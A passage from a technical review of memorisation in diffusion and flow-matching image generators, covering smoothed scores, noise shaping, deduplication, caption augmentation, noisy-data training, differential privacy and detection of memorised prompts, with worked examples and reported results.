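Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon (2023), in *Closed-Form Diffusion Models*, average the score over small shifts of the input. In flow matching notation, they replace the weighted average $m_N(x,t)$ of the training points with

$$\bar m(x,t)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M m_N(x+\kappa\,\xi_j,\ t),$$

where the $\xi_j$ are random vectors and $\kappa$ is the smoothing width. The velocity becomes $(\bar m-x)/(1-t)$. Late in sampling, each term of the sum is the training point nearest to one shifted position. Shifts that cross a Voronoi boundary bring in a neighbouring training point, so the sampler heads for an average of several points. Scarvelis and colleagues prove that with ever smaller steps the samples converge to averages of $M$ training points, where the same point may count more than once. Groups of points that lie close together get more weight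 than scattered ones.

Two training points on a line, at 0 and 1, are enough to show the effect. Suppose the noise is already low and the smoothing uses four fixed shifts, $-3a$, $-a$, $a$ and $3a$, with $a=0.1$. If the sampler is at $x=0.35$, the shifted positions are 0.05, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.65. Only the last is nearer to 1 than to 0, so the nearest training points average 0.25, and the sampler moves there. It then stays at 0.25, because again only one shifted position is above 0.5.

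| $a$ | Possible endpoints |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

With $a=0.02$, only samplers within 0.02 of the midpoint end there, and the rest copy training points. With $a=1$, every sampler ends at the mean of the data. Between these extremes the samples are new, but they take only a few values unless the shifts change from sample to sample.

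Scarvelis and colleagues found a similar optimum on a checkerboard-shaped distribution with 500 training points. A little smoothing reduced the Wasserstein distance to 5,000 true samples. With much more smoothing, the samples spread over the convex hull of the data, including the empty squares, and the distance rose rapidly.

Scarvelis and colleagues also generated butterfly pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and compared them with those of a diffusion model trained for about five hours. The smoothed formula had a kernel inception distance (KID) of 0.011 and the trained model 0.022, where lower is better. Like the FID, the KID compares two sets of images in a classifier's feature space. The formula took 0.4 seconds per picture on a laptop processor, and the trained model took 1.2 seconds on a graphics processor. But the butterflies all have nearly the same position and pose, so an average of several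 still looks like a butterfly, though a softer one. The researchers do not expect the method to work for most photographs.

For faces, they averaged the codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Their samples had a KID of 0.092, compared with 0.108 for a variational autoencoder, which decodes random Gaussian codes. Before measuring this, they discarded every sample identical to its nearest training code, so smoothing alone had not eliminated copying. *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026) uses the same smoothed average.

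Tempering the weights keeps several training points in the average more directly. It evens out the weights by dividing the exponents in the softmax by a temperature greater than one. A constant temperature $\theta$ only delays copying, because the weights at noise level $\sigma$ are then the ordinary weights at noise level $\sqrt\theta\,\sigma$, which still tends to zero. To keep the weights from concentrating on one training point, the temperature has to grow like $1/\sigma^2$. The weights then remain those of a fixed noise level $b$, and the sample moves until it equals the weighted average of the training points computed at its own position. This happens at the stationary points of the kernel density estimate with bandwidth $b$, and almost all trajectories end at its peaks. For training points at $\pm1$, the peaks are at about $\pm0.88$ when $b=0.8$, and there is a single peak at 0 when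 $b$ is 1 or more. The samples are no longer exact copies, but there are fewer distinct samples than training points.

Ruthotto and Treister object that hand-smoothed fields of this kind, including tempered ones, do not minimise any regularised loss. Practitioners must set the amount of smoothing by hand or tune it against the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. They also note that nobody has analysed how much the smoothed fields change when the training data change slightly.

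### Smoothing the log-density

Averaging the score over shifts has a different effect from averaging the density. The score is the gradient of $\log p^N$, and with the same shifts everywhere, averaging commutes with taking the gradient. The smoothed score is therefore the score of a new density,

$$\tilde p(x,t)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\mathbb E_\xi\big[\log p^N(x+\kappa\xi,\,t)\big]\Big),$$

whereas a kernel density estimate averages the density itself.

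For a single training point at the origin and noise level $\sigma$, smoothing the density with a Gaussian of width $\kappa$ raises the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+\kappa^2$. The log-density is $-|x|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and smoothing it with the same Gaussian only changes the constant, so the variance stays at $\sigma^2$.

When several training points lie on a flat surface, smoothing spreads probability along the surface but not away from it. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, prove this by splitting the squared distance to each training point into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is the same for every training point, so it drops out of the softmax weights. It contributes only a quadratic term to the log-density, and smoothing leaves that term's gradient unchanged.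 Smoothing in all directions therefore gives exactly the same result as smoothing only along the surface, even though the formula contains no information about where the surface is.

An evenly spaced row of training points in the plane shows how much smoothing this takes. Suppose the spacing is 1 and the noise is already low. Without smoothing, the denoiser returns the training point nearest the sampler. With $\kappa=0.5$, when the sampler is 0.1 along the row from a training point, the denoiser's averaged output is about 0.099 from that point, so the sampler is already almost where the denoiser would send it. The table shows how much of a small distance to the nearest training point remains after the noise level falls by a factor of 1,000.

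| Smoothing width $\kappa$ | Fraction left along the line | Fraction left perpendicular to the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.001 |

A kernel density estimate with bandwidth 0.5 also fills the gaps along this line, but scatters the samples by 0.5 to either side of it. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies training points spaced evenly along a line and likewise finds that smoothing the score produces samples between them. It also reports theoretical and experimental evidence that trained networks have a similar effect, even without explicit regularisation.

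On a curved surface, the separation is only approximate. An average of two neighbouring points on a circle lies on the chord between them, inside the circle. With eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the chord between neighbours is about 0.08 inside the circle, and with 16 points it is 0.02 inside. Farghly and colleagues measured how well the smoothed model predicted 1,000 points on a true circle. As the smoothing width increased, the error fell and then rose. On a wavy circle, slight smoothing preserved the waves, more smoothing gave a plain circle, and still more moved the samples to the centre.

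Their theorem for curved surfaces bounds the difference between smoothing in all directions and smoothing along the surface. The bound grows with $K/r$, where $K$ is the size of the shifts perpendicular to the surface and $r$ is the surface's reach (for a circle, the radius). The theorem requires $K < r/96$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. If the surface has few dimensions, shifts with standard deviation $\kappa$ in each coordinate have a perpendicular size of about $55\kappa$, so $\kappa$ would have to be below roughly $r/5300$. Such narrow smoothing could fill the gaps between training images only if the training set were extremely dense.

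A sampler's outputs also do not generally follow the log-smoothed density. *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) points out that a sampler reaches this density if it runs correction steps, which are random moves at a fixed noise level, until the distribution stops changing. Without these steps, the endpoints depend on the whole trajectory, as in the example with two training points at 0 and 1.

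Farghly and colleagues tested the idea on 100 training images of handwritten 4s, encoded in 32 dimensions by an autoencoder. As they smoothed the score more, the samples changed from copies of the training images into new images that still looked like 4s. Some were closer to 4s outside the training set than to any in it. Samples from a kernel density estimate moved away from the 4s inside and outside the training set at the same rate and soon became illegible.

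However, smoothing does not identify the correct surface. In two-dimensional tests, Farghly and colleagues obtained different curves from the same training points by changing the directions of the shifts. Where data are sparse, the choice of smoothing determines how the model fills the gaps.

### Noise shaped to the data

The shape of the noise can also follow the data from the start. In *Carré du champ flow matching* (Bamberger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), the noise around each training point fades only in directions perpendicular to the data. (The carré du champ is an operator from the theory of diffusion that measures local variation.) At time $t$, the noised versions of a training point $y$ follow

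$$\mathcal N\Big(t\,y,\ \big[(1-t)I+t\,\Gamma(y)^{1/2}\big]^2\Big).$$

The matrix $\Gamma(y)$ is a local covariance, estimated from the neighbours of $y$ with more weight on closer ones. Setting $\Gamma=0$ gives ordinary flow matching. At $t=1$, the noised training set is a mixture of Gaussians with covariances $\Gamma(x^{(i)})$, which is a kernel density estimate with kernels stretched along the data. The exact minimiser of the new loss generates samples from this mixture instead of the training points, so a network can approach the minimiser without learning to copy those points.

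For eight evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, averaging over the point at $(1,0)$ and its two neighbours with equal weights gives a standard deviation of 0.58 along the circle's tangent and 0.14 perpendicular to it. Bamberger and colleagues then shrink the covariance and keep only its largest directions, so that the bump lies along the tangent. Because the tangent is straight, a sample that has moved half the spacing along it is about 0.07 outside the circle. In their experiment with eight points, ordinary flow matching put nearly all the probability on the training points, while their method spread it around the circle.

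The method reduces copying but somewhat lowers quality. Bamberger and colleagues trained it and ordinary flow matching on 40 to 200 points from a laser scan of Mount Rainier. Late in training, samples from ordinary flow matching were closer to the true surface, but this was largely because they copied training points, and the reconstructed terrain was patchy. The new method produced smoother terrain and predicted unseen points better.

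Another test used two circles of different sizes, with eight training points on each. With ordinary flow matching, samples on the large circle collapsed onto the training points while the model was still learning the small circle, so no single stopping time suited both. The new method copied training points much less on the large circle, and its sample quality still improved with training.

The evidence is weaker on single-cell gene activity data, where the models had to reconstruct a missing time point. The error fell from 48.3 to 46.7 on one dataset and from 57.3 to 54.4 on the other, and by similar amounts when the researchers paired cells across time points by optimal transport. In all four comparisons, the improvement was smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations over five runs. Developers must also tune the number of neighbours, the number of directions to keep and the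 overall strength of the noise.

### One large step at the end

The unmodified empirical score can also produce new samples if the sampler takes its last step from a higher noise level. In *Resolving memorization in empirical diffusion model for manifold data in high-dimensional spaces* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the sampler follows the exact ODE down to a noise level $h$ and then makes a single "inertia" update:

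$$\hat x=\frac{x+\sigma^2(\delta)\,s^N(x,\delta)}{m(\delta)}=\sum_n w_n(x,\delta)\,x^{(n)} .$$

The inertia step returns the output of the empirical denoiser at the stopping time $\delta$, which is a weighted average of the training points. At $\delta$, several neighbours still contribute to the average. Continuing the ODE would recompute the weights at ever lower noise until one training point had all the weight.

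Before the step, the sample is a training point plus noise. The part of the noise perpendicular to the surface adds nearly the same amount to the squared distance from every nearby training point, so it hardly affects the weights, and the step removes it. The part along the surface remains because it changes which neighbours are closest. For the evenly spaced row of points with $h=0.5$, the step puts the sample exactly on the line and moves it along the line by at most about 0.02. The result is close to a kernel density estimate confined to the surface, which otherwise requires knowing the surface.

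Lyu and colleagues prove an error rate for data on a smooth, closed $p$-dimensional surface. With bandwidth $h=N^{-1/(p+4)}$, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the samples and the population is at most of order $N^{-2/(p+4)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The bandwidth has the same form as in the empirical Bayes theory, where the variance was $N^{-2/(d+4)}$, but with the surface's dimension $p$ in place of the number of pixels $d$. A model that copies its training data has an error of order $N^{-1/p}$. The table shows how many times more data the smoothed model and the copying model each need to halve their error at these rates.

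| Dimension of the surface $p$ | With the inertia step | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 131,072 | about 1.1 billion |

The inertia step has the better rate only in five or more dimensions. There, for large $N$, the distribution of its samples is closer to the population than the training set is, which a copying model cannot achieve. In lower dimensions, the theorem does not show any advantage over copying.

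Lyu and colleagues tested the rate on random rotations of four-dimensional space, which form a six-dimensional surface. They placed this surface in a 50-dimensional space and used between 256 and 16,384 training points. The errors of both methods fell at about the predicted rates. With 2,048 points, increasing the dimension of the surrounding space from 16 to 512 made almost no difference.

These tests did not use photographs, and the proof needs a training point within about $h$ of every position on the surface. If images are sparser than that, the exact denoiser has no group of close neighbours to average. An inertia step from below the collapse level then returns a copy of one training image, and a step from well above it returns a blurred average of many.

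## Which changes to data, training or sampling reduce copying in practice?

Averaging neighbouring training images can't produce most photographs, so image generators need a trained network. To reduce copying, a developer can change the network's training data, its training procedure, or how it generates images.

### Removing duplicates

A network memorises an image sooner if the image is repeated many times in its training data, so one remedy is to delete the repeats. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3, an open text-to-image model, did this before training. According to their technical report, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), they computed an SSCD vector for each image, sorted the vectors into 16,000 clusters, and removed near-duplicates within each cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, this takes about 1/16,000 as many comparisons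 as checking every pair, but it misses duplicates that fall into different clusters.

To measure the effect of removing near-duplicates, the developers compared two models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They trained one on data with only exact duplicates removed, and the other on data with near-duplicates removed as well. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images and looked for groups of ten that were nearly identical. Removing near-duplicates reduced the number of potentially memorised images fivefold. The test favoured deduplication because it used the most duplicated images, and it missed any image that appeared fewer than ten times in 500 attempts.

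The effect is smaller for datasets with fewer duplicates. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues removed the duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, and the number of training images they could recover fell 23%, from 1,280 to 986. *TACO* points out that deduplication can also fail to prevent template copying, because images with similar compositions and captions need not be near-duplicates.

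### Several captions for each image

If a caption occurs with only one image, the network can use it to look up that image. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), a follow-up by Somepalli and colleagues to their first study of copying, tests whether more varied captions prevent this. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 10,000 captioned images. In one version, a captioning network wrote 20 extra captions for each image, and they chose among these at random during training. The table gives the similarity between generated and training images; lower values mean less copying. For the last column, they trained on some images and their captions five times as often as on the rest.

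| Change | Applied during | No duplicates | Duplicated images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 20 extra captions per image | training | 0.420 | 0.470 |
| Noise added to the encoded caption | training | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Some captions replaced with random words | training | 0.565 | 0.580 |
| Random words put into the prompt | sampling | 0.524 | 0.555 |
| Random numbers put into the prompt | sampling | 0.556 | 0.568 |

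Extra captions reduced copying the most, although they would not help a network that reached the exact solution. If all 21 captions belong to a single image, the exact conditional denoiser returns that image for each of them. The benefit must therefore come from incomplete training, in which the network sees each image-caption pair about a twentieth as often. All these changes reportedly had little effect on FID or on how well images matched their prompts.

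Stable Diffusion 3 was also trained on captions that were half original and half machine-written. Its developers chose this mixture to make the model follow prompts better, and it raised the score on a prompt-following test from 43% to 50%. They did not present it as a way to reduce copying.

### Training on corrupted images

Ambient Diffusion, a method by Daras and others, trains a network only on corrupted images, for example with missing pixels or added noise. Because the network is never given a clean training image, it has less opportunity to copy one.

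The network can still learn to predict clean images. Suppose that the only available version of an image $x_0$ is $x_n=x_0+\sigma_n\eta$. For training at a higher noise level $\sigma$, the developer adds more noise to $x_n$ and obtains $x$. Under the variance-exploding schedule, the averages given $x$ satisfy

$$\mathbb E[x_n\,|\,x]=\Big(1-\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)\,\mathbb E[x_0\,|\,x]+\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma^2}\,x .$$

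The developer replaces $\mathbb E[x_0|x]$ on the right-hand side with the network's output $D(x)$ and trains the network so that the whole expression predicts $x_n$. For example, with $\sigma_n=1$ and $\sigma=2$, the prediction is $0.75\,D(x)+0.25\,x$. Given unlimited noisy data, $D$ becomes the population denoiser. The method works only at noise levels above $\sigma_n$, so the model lacks good information about fine detail.

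In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) therefore train on noisy images only at noise levels above $\sigma_n$, and on clean ones below it. They add noise to each training image once, before training, and reuse that version in every epoch, because with fresh noise each time the network could average the noise away and recover the original.

Samples keep their fine detail because strong noise hides it anyway. At $\sigma=2$, a good denoiser multiplies a broad pattern of strength 5 by about 0.86 and a faint texture of strength 0.3 by about 0.02. So the sampler forms the layout at high noise and adds texture at low noise, where the network has trained on clean images.

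Shah and colleagues also ask whether good denoising requires memorisation, adapting an argument that Feldman made for classifiers. Suppose a dataset of $N$ images contains a single picture of some rare kind, such as one breed of dog. If that kind makes up about $1/N$ of the population, memorising the picture improves the predictions for all others like it. At a fixed noise level, they show that

$$\text{population error}\ \ge\ \text{error on unseen data}+\tau_1\times\text{error on kinds seen once},$$

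where $\tau_1$ is large if many kinds have a frequency near $1/N$. Noise makes different kinds harder to tell apart, so they merge into larger groups and $\tau_1$ falls. At high noise, a denoiser therefore loses little by not memorising.

The experiments compare four ways of training on small sets of face photographs from the FFHQ dataset. A sample counts as a copy if its similarity to a training image exceeds 0.9 in the feature space of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

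| Training method | FID, 300 images | Copies, 300 images | FID, 1,000 images | Copies, 1,000 images | FID, 3,000 images | Copies, 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.2 | 47.9% | 12.3 | 33.9% | 6.4 | 0.46% |
| Images with missing pixels | 23.4 | 30.3% | 15.7 | 10.1% | 7.4 | 0.43% |
| Noisy images only | 27.9 | 10.6% | 25.6 | 6.5% | 16.3 | 0.36% |
| Noisy images at high noise only | 15.1 | 29.9% | 11.3 | 7.5% | 6.5 | 0.42% |

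Training on noisy images alone reduces copying most but produces much worse images. The mixed method leads to about as little copying as training with missing pixels and keeps the FID of standard training. With 3,000 training images, there is hardly any copying to prevent. On CIFAR-10, the mixed method reduced copies from 57% to 10% with 300 training images, but only from 43% to 26% with 1,000.

These gains depend on the network not learning the exact solution. Below the noise level $\sigma_n$, the exact solution is the ordinary empirical score, which takes almost every starting point to a training image. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the combined sampler does not copy "under reasonable smoothness assumptions", and the smoothness would have to come from the network. They argue that noisy images are harder to memorise because noise can't be compressed. If the network has not memorised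 them, the sampler can reach $\sigma_n$ far from any noised training image.

If $\sigma_n$ is too low, the network trains on clean images at nearly all noise levels that matter, and if it is too high, the sampler has enough time below it to reach a training image. With 300 portraits, values between 0.4 and 4 were useful compromises.

*Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) uses heavy masking during training. With 10,000 celebrity portraits as training data, its samples were on average farther from their nearest training images than those of a standard model, at a similar or lower FID. This average doesn't show how many samples were copies.

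### Fine-tuning and the choice of noise levels

Besides stopping early or raising the learning rate, a developer can train only some of the model's parameters. This matters most in fine-tuning, where a trained model is trained further on a small set of images. In the experiments on captions, generated images were less similar to the training images when the text encoder, which turns prompts into vectors, stayed fixed during fine-tuning. The difference was largest when each image had its own caption.

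Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts learning further by training only a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. Even this can be enough to store a few pictures, so *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) filters the learned correction. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on portraits, with one image repeated up to 100 times. After filtering, the SSCD similarity between the samples and that image stayed around 0.5. The paper takes this to mean that copying is unlikely, but other studies use 0.5 as their threshold for a copy, so some of these samples may be borderline.

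Vu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Control in Diffusion Models from Denoising-Centric Perspective*, change how often training samples each noise level. They estimate that a time $t$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $p(t)\,m^2(t)/\sigma^2(t)$, where $p(t)$ is the probability of choosing $t$. By this estimate, low noise levels dominate standard training, which they see as a cause of memorisation. They draw $t$ from a normal distribution centred on higher noise levels, mixed with a few uniform draws so that every level still occurs.

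They tested this by training existing models for 30 more epochs on Pokémon pictures, flowers and heart recordings. The samples came closer to the training data as they emphasised higher noise levels. For the Pokémon pictures, the Wasserstein distance between the two along the main direction of variation fell from 7.2 to 0.4. They interpret this as less memorisation and a better match to the data. However, they did not count copies, and a model that copied every training image equally often would also have a distance near zero.

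Training more at high noise levels could even increase copying. Changing $p(t)$ doesn't change the exact minimiser, only which parts of it a network fits well. In the experiments of Bertrand and colleagues, new images arose because the network failed to fit the exact solution early in sampling, when the noise is high. More training at those levels might remove this failure.

### Differential privacy

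Differential privacy is the only remedy here with a mathematical guarantee for every training image. It requires that adding or removing any one image hardly changes the probability of any outcome of training. Let $M(X)$ be the model that a randomised training procedure produces from a dataset $X$. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one image and every set $S$ of possible models,

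$$\mathbb P[M(X)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb P[M(X')\in S]+\delta .$$

The usual way to achieve this limits the size of each image's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum at every training step.

The guarantee also covers whatever the model later generates. Suppose a model that never trained on a certain photograph has a one-in-a-million chance of generating a near-copy of it in a single attempt. With $\delta=10^{-5}$, training on the photograph can raise this chance to at most about 13 in a million for $\varepsilon=1$, but to 2.2% for $\varepsilon=10$, because $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The true probabilities may be much lower. Duplicates weaken the guarantee because $\varepsilon$ becomes ten times as large for ten copies of the same photograph, so private training still needs deduplicated data.

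*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) trains the same system on four image datasets with $\varepsilon=10$ and without any privacy noise. Privacy worsened the FID on all four, from 1.1 to 2.5, 5.7 to 11.6, 7.0 to 20.0 and 6.6 to 20.3. It reduced visual quality much more than it reduced the images' usefulness for training classifiers, whose accuracy fell by between 0.1 and 2.9 percentage points.

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) proposes a sampler that avoids private training. It uses the exact empirical denoiser of a random subset of the private images for a few steps, then completes the image with a network trained on public images. With $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.3, alternating more often between adding noise and denoising lowered the FID from 45.7 to 30.4. For comparison, the paper lists FIDs of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 on small celebrity portraits for private diffusion models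 at $\varepsilon=10$.

Private training has mostly been tested at small scale. *StraightDP* (2026) adapts it to rectified-flow transformers, the type of network in Stable Diffusion 3, but its main experiments use handwritten digits. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) finds, also on digits, that private diffusion models reveal more about which images they trained on than private generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, do.

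One way to reduce the drawbacks of a privacy guarantee is to protect only part of the information in each image. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats a blurred version of each image as public and guarantees privacy only for the remaining detail. A model could then reproduce the layout and colours of a training photograph without violating the guarantee.

### Sampling the network's weights

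In *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) take a network that already copies and randomly change its weights. In the basic version, called the Laplace approximation, they draw new weights from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $\theta^*$, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The weights move far in directions where the loss is flat and little where it curves sharply. The standard deviation is 0.01 in a direction with second derivative 10,000 and 1 in a direction with second derivative 1.

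This Gaussian describes the loss well only near $\theta^*$, and a large step can ruin the network. The Riemannian version therefore follows a curved path $\alpha$ that starts at $\theta^*$ in the randomly drawn direction. For the loss $L$, the path obeys

$$\ddot\alpha=-\frac{\dot\alpha^{\top}H(\alpha)\,\dot\alpha}{1+|\nabla L(\alpha)|^2}\,\nabla L(\alpha).$$

Where the loss curves upward along the path, the right-hand side bends the path back towards lower loss. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that the curved path never ends farther from $\theta^*$ than the straight step does. In a one-dimensional test with two training points, the straight steps reduced copying more, but the curved paths gave samples closer to the population.

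Gegenfurtner and colleagues also trained a U-Net on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images until about 90% of its samples were copies, then perturbed only its first layer to limit the computation. The share of copies fell, and it fell more with the curved paths. But the samples were mostly the same pictures with noise added, and the researchers say the reduction seems to come only from this noise.

Adding random noise to a sample can stop it from counting as a copy under the one-third rule, applied here to squared distances, even though it still shows the same picture. For example, a sample at distance 3 from one training image and 10 from the other close ones counts as a copy, since 9 is less than a third of 100. Noise of size 8 raises the squared distances to about 73 and 164, and the sample no longer counts because 73 is more than a third of 164.

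### Detecting a copy while the model generates it

Text-to-image models usually predict the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_p$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$). Classifier-free guidance then exaggerates the difference to make the image fit the prompt:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing),\qquad s>1 .$$

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that this difference is unusually large for memorised prompts. The exact solution suggests that this is because a prompt that determines the image pushes the sample strongly in one direction from the first step. Under the variance-exploding schedule, the difference is the gap between the outputs of the conditional and unconditional denoisers, divided by $\sigma$. In the earlier example with labelled training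 points, its size at $x=1$ and $\sigma=5$ is 0.48 for label A, which belongs to a single point, and 0.21 for label B, which two points share.

Wen and colleagues tested this on 500 prompts that Stable Diffusion 1 was known to have memorised and 2,000 others. With one image and one sampling step, which took 0.2 seconds, they detected 76% of the memorised prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. With four images and ten steps, they detected 98%. An earlier method, which generates many complete images and checks whether they are similar, detected 52% in about 40 seconds.

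Even a false alarm rate of 1% matters if copying is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 leads to a copy, the detector that uses one image and one step would flag about 13 harmless prompts for each memorised one. A service that altered the images from flagged prompts would mostly affect users whose prompts were harmless.

After detecting a memorised prompt, the service can tell the user which words to change. Wen and colleagues find these words by measuring how strongly each one affects the difference between the network's noise predictions with and without the prompt. The service can also adjust the encoded prompt by gradient descent until this difference is small at the first sampling step. During training, a developer can use the same difference to skip image-caption pairs that the network seems to have memorised.

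Shah and colleagues combined their noisy training with Wen and colleagues' approach when fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images. With ordinary training, the most similar 5% of samples had a similarity above 0.649. Noisy training alone lowered this threshold only to 0.636, because it does not weaken the link between caption and image. Wen and colleagues' approach alone lowered it to 0.300, and the two together lowered it to 0.267. The combination also raised the FID from 18.2 to 20.7 and reduced the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.306 to 0.293.

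Later methods try to weaken only the part of the prompt's influence that causes copying. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) look for this part in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image. They compare the attention of each layer's parallel heads with and without the prompt, and find that memorised prompts produce unusually large differences in a few heads of the first four layers. Suppressing the three heads with the largest differences greatly reduced copying, while suppressing the three with the smallest had almost no effect.

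Their method removes only part of these heads' output. If $h_c$ and $h_u$ are a head's outputs with and without the prompt, and $r=h_c-h_u$, they replace $h_c$ with

$$h_c-\lambda\,\frac{\langle h_c,r\rangle}{|r|^2}\,r .$$

With $\lambda=1$, this removes the component of $h_c$ along $r$. The table gives average results for known memorised prompts on two versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Layers treated | SSCD similarity, version 1.4 | CLIP score, version 1.4 | SSCD similarity, version 2.0 | CLIP score, version 2.0 |
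|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.301 | 0.63 | 0.295 |
| First four | 0.16 | 0.259 | 0.27 | 0.273 |
| All sixteen | 0.07 | 0.174 | 0.15 | 0.221 |

Treating the first four layers removes most of the copying but moderately reduces prompt fidelity. Some loss may be unavoidable, since the caption often belongs to the copied image. Lian and colleagues compared their method with six others, including Wen and colleagues' prompt adjustment, and theirs had the best balance of similarity and CLIP score on both versions. It took 1,115 seconds for 500 images, compared with 1,490 for the prompt adjustment and 5,420 for the slowest method.

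*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) finds a simpler cause of copying in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion pads short prompts to a fixed length, and the padding vectors are nearly identical to the vector at the end of the prompt, which amplifies that vector's influence on the image. Masking some of these vectors reduces copying without extra computation, and the same prompt again produces different images from different starting noise.

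Other methods redirect the sampler instead of weakening the prompt. *You Don't Need All That Attention* pushes the sample away from the training image and towards a different image that still fits the prompt. *TACO* steers only the region where it detects copying, so the rest of the image can stay unchanged. *Broken Memories* (2026) checks for signs of copying at every step and intervenes again if they return. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026) strengthens the influence of the prompt's content, which the other methods may lose.

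### Evidence from deployed models

Developers of widely used image generators have publicly described few of these remedies. Deduplication is the best documented, but the fivefold reduction was measured on models that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 trained for the test, not on Stable Diffusion 3 itself. The commercial image generator Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid imitations of a famous portrait of an Afghan girl, but Wen and colleagues note that other prompts could still produce the picture.

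Methods that act during sampling are the easiest to test at full scale, because researchers can apply them to released models without further training. Lian and colleagues, for example, also ran experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, whereas Shah and colleagues trained from scratch on at most 3,000 images and Gegenfurtner and colleagues used 1,000. Sampling methods are also easier to bypass, because they leave the weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the protection, and by Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition the model has still memorised the images.

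## Does a model that does not copy learn the data distribution?

Researchers judge most remedies for copying by how many copies remain and how far the FID rises. A model can do well on both measures without having learned the population distribution. The test loss, which is the loss on unseen images, is also not enough to tell whether a model has learned it.

### No copies, a low test loss and the right distribution

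Avoiding copies is not enough, because a Gaussian fitted to photographs copies none of them but generates only coloured clouds.

A low test loss doesn't rule out copies. A model could draw a new image from the population 99% of the time and return a training image 1% of the time. Its density would be at least 0.99 times the population density everywhere, so the KL divergence of the population from the model would be at most $-\ln 0.99\approx0.01$. With the loss weighting $\lambda=g/2$, the exact score of this model would have a test loss at most about 0.01 above the lowest possible value. A developer would hardly notice such a small difference.

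A low test loss can also hide a wrong distribution. Suppose half of the population are pandas and half are seashores, and a model generates perfect pictures of both but makes 90% of them pandas. The KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51 .$$

This error of 40 percentage points in the share of pandas raises the test loss by at most 0.00017 per pixel value for an image with 3,072 values. Only the lowest possible test loss guarantees the right distribution, and nobody knows what that loss is for photographs.

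In trained networks too, a lower test loss does not always mean better samples. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets of many sizes on 2,048 portraits and stopped training each one at its lowest test loss. Larger networks always had a lower test loss, but the FID rose and then fell again as the networks grew. They suspect that stopping at the best FID instead would remove this peak.

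### Fitting the training data makes the score worse

In supervised learning, a large network can fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that a score can't do this without an enormous dataset. If it is close to the empirical score on the noised training data and close to the population score on the noised population, down to a low noise level $\sigma$, then

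$$N\ \ge\ \big(8\sqrt d\,\sigma\big)^{-d'/2},$$

where $d'$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For $d'=30$ and noise of total size $\sqrt d\,\sigma=0.01$, this is about $3\times10^{16}$ training images. The reason is that a sampler using such a score would approximately follow both the noised training set and the noised population. These two distributions would then have to be close to each other, which at low noise takes exponentially many points.

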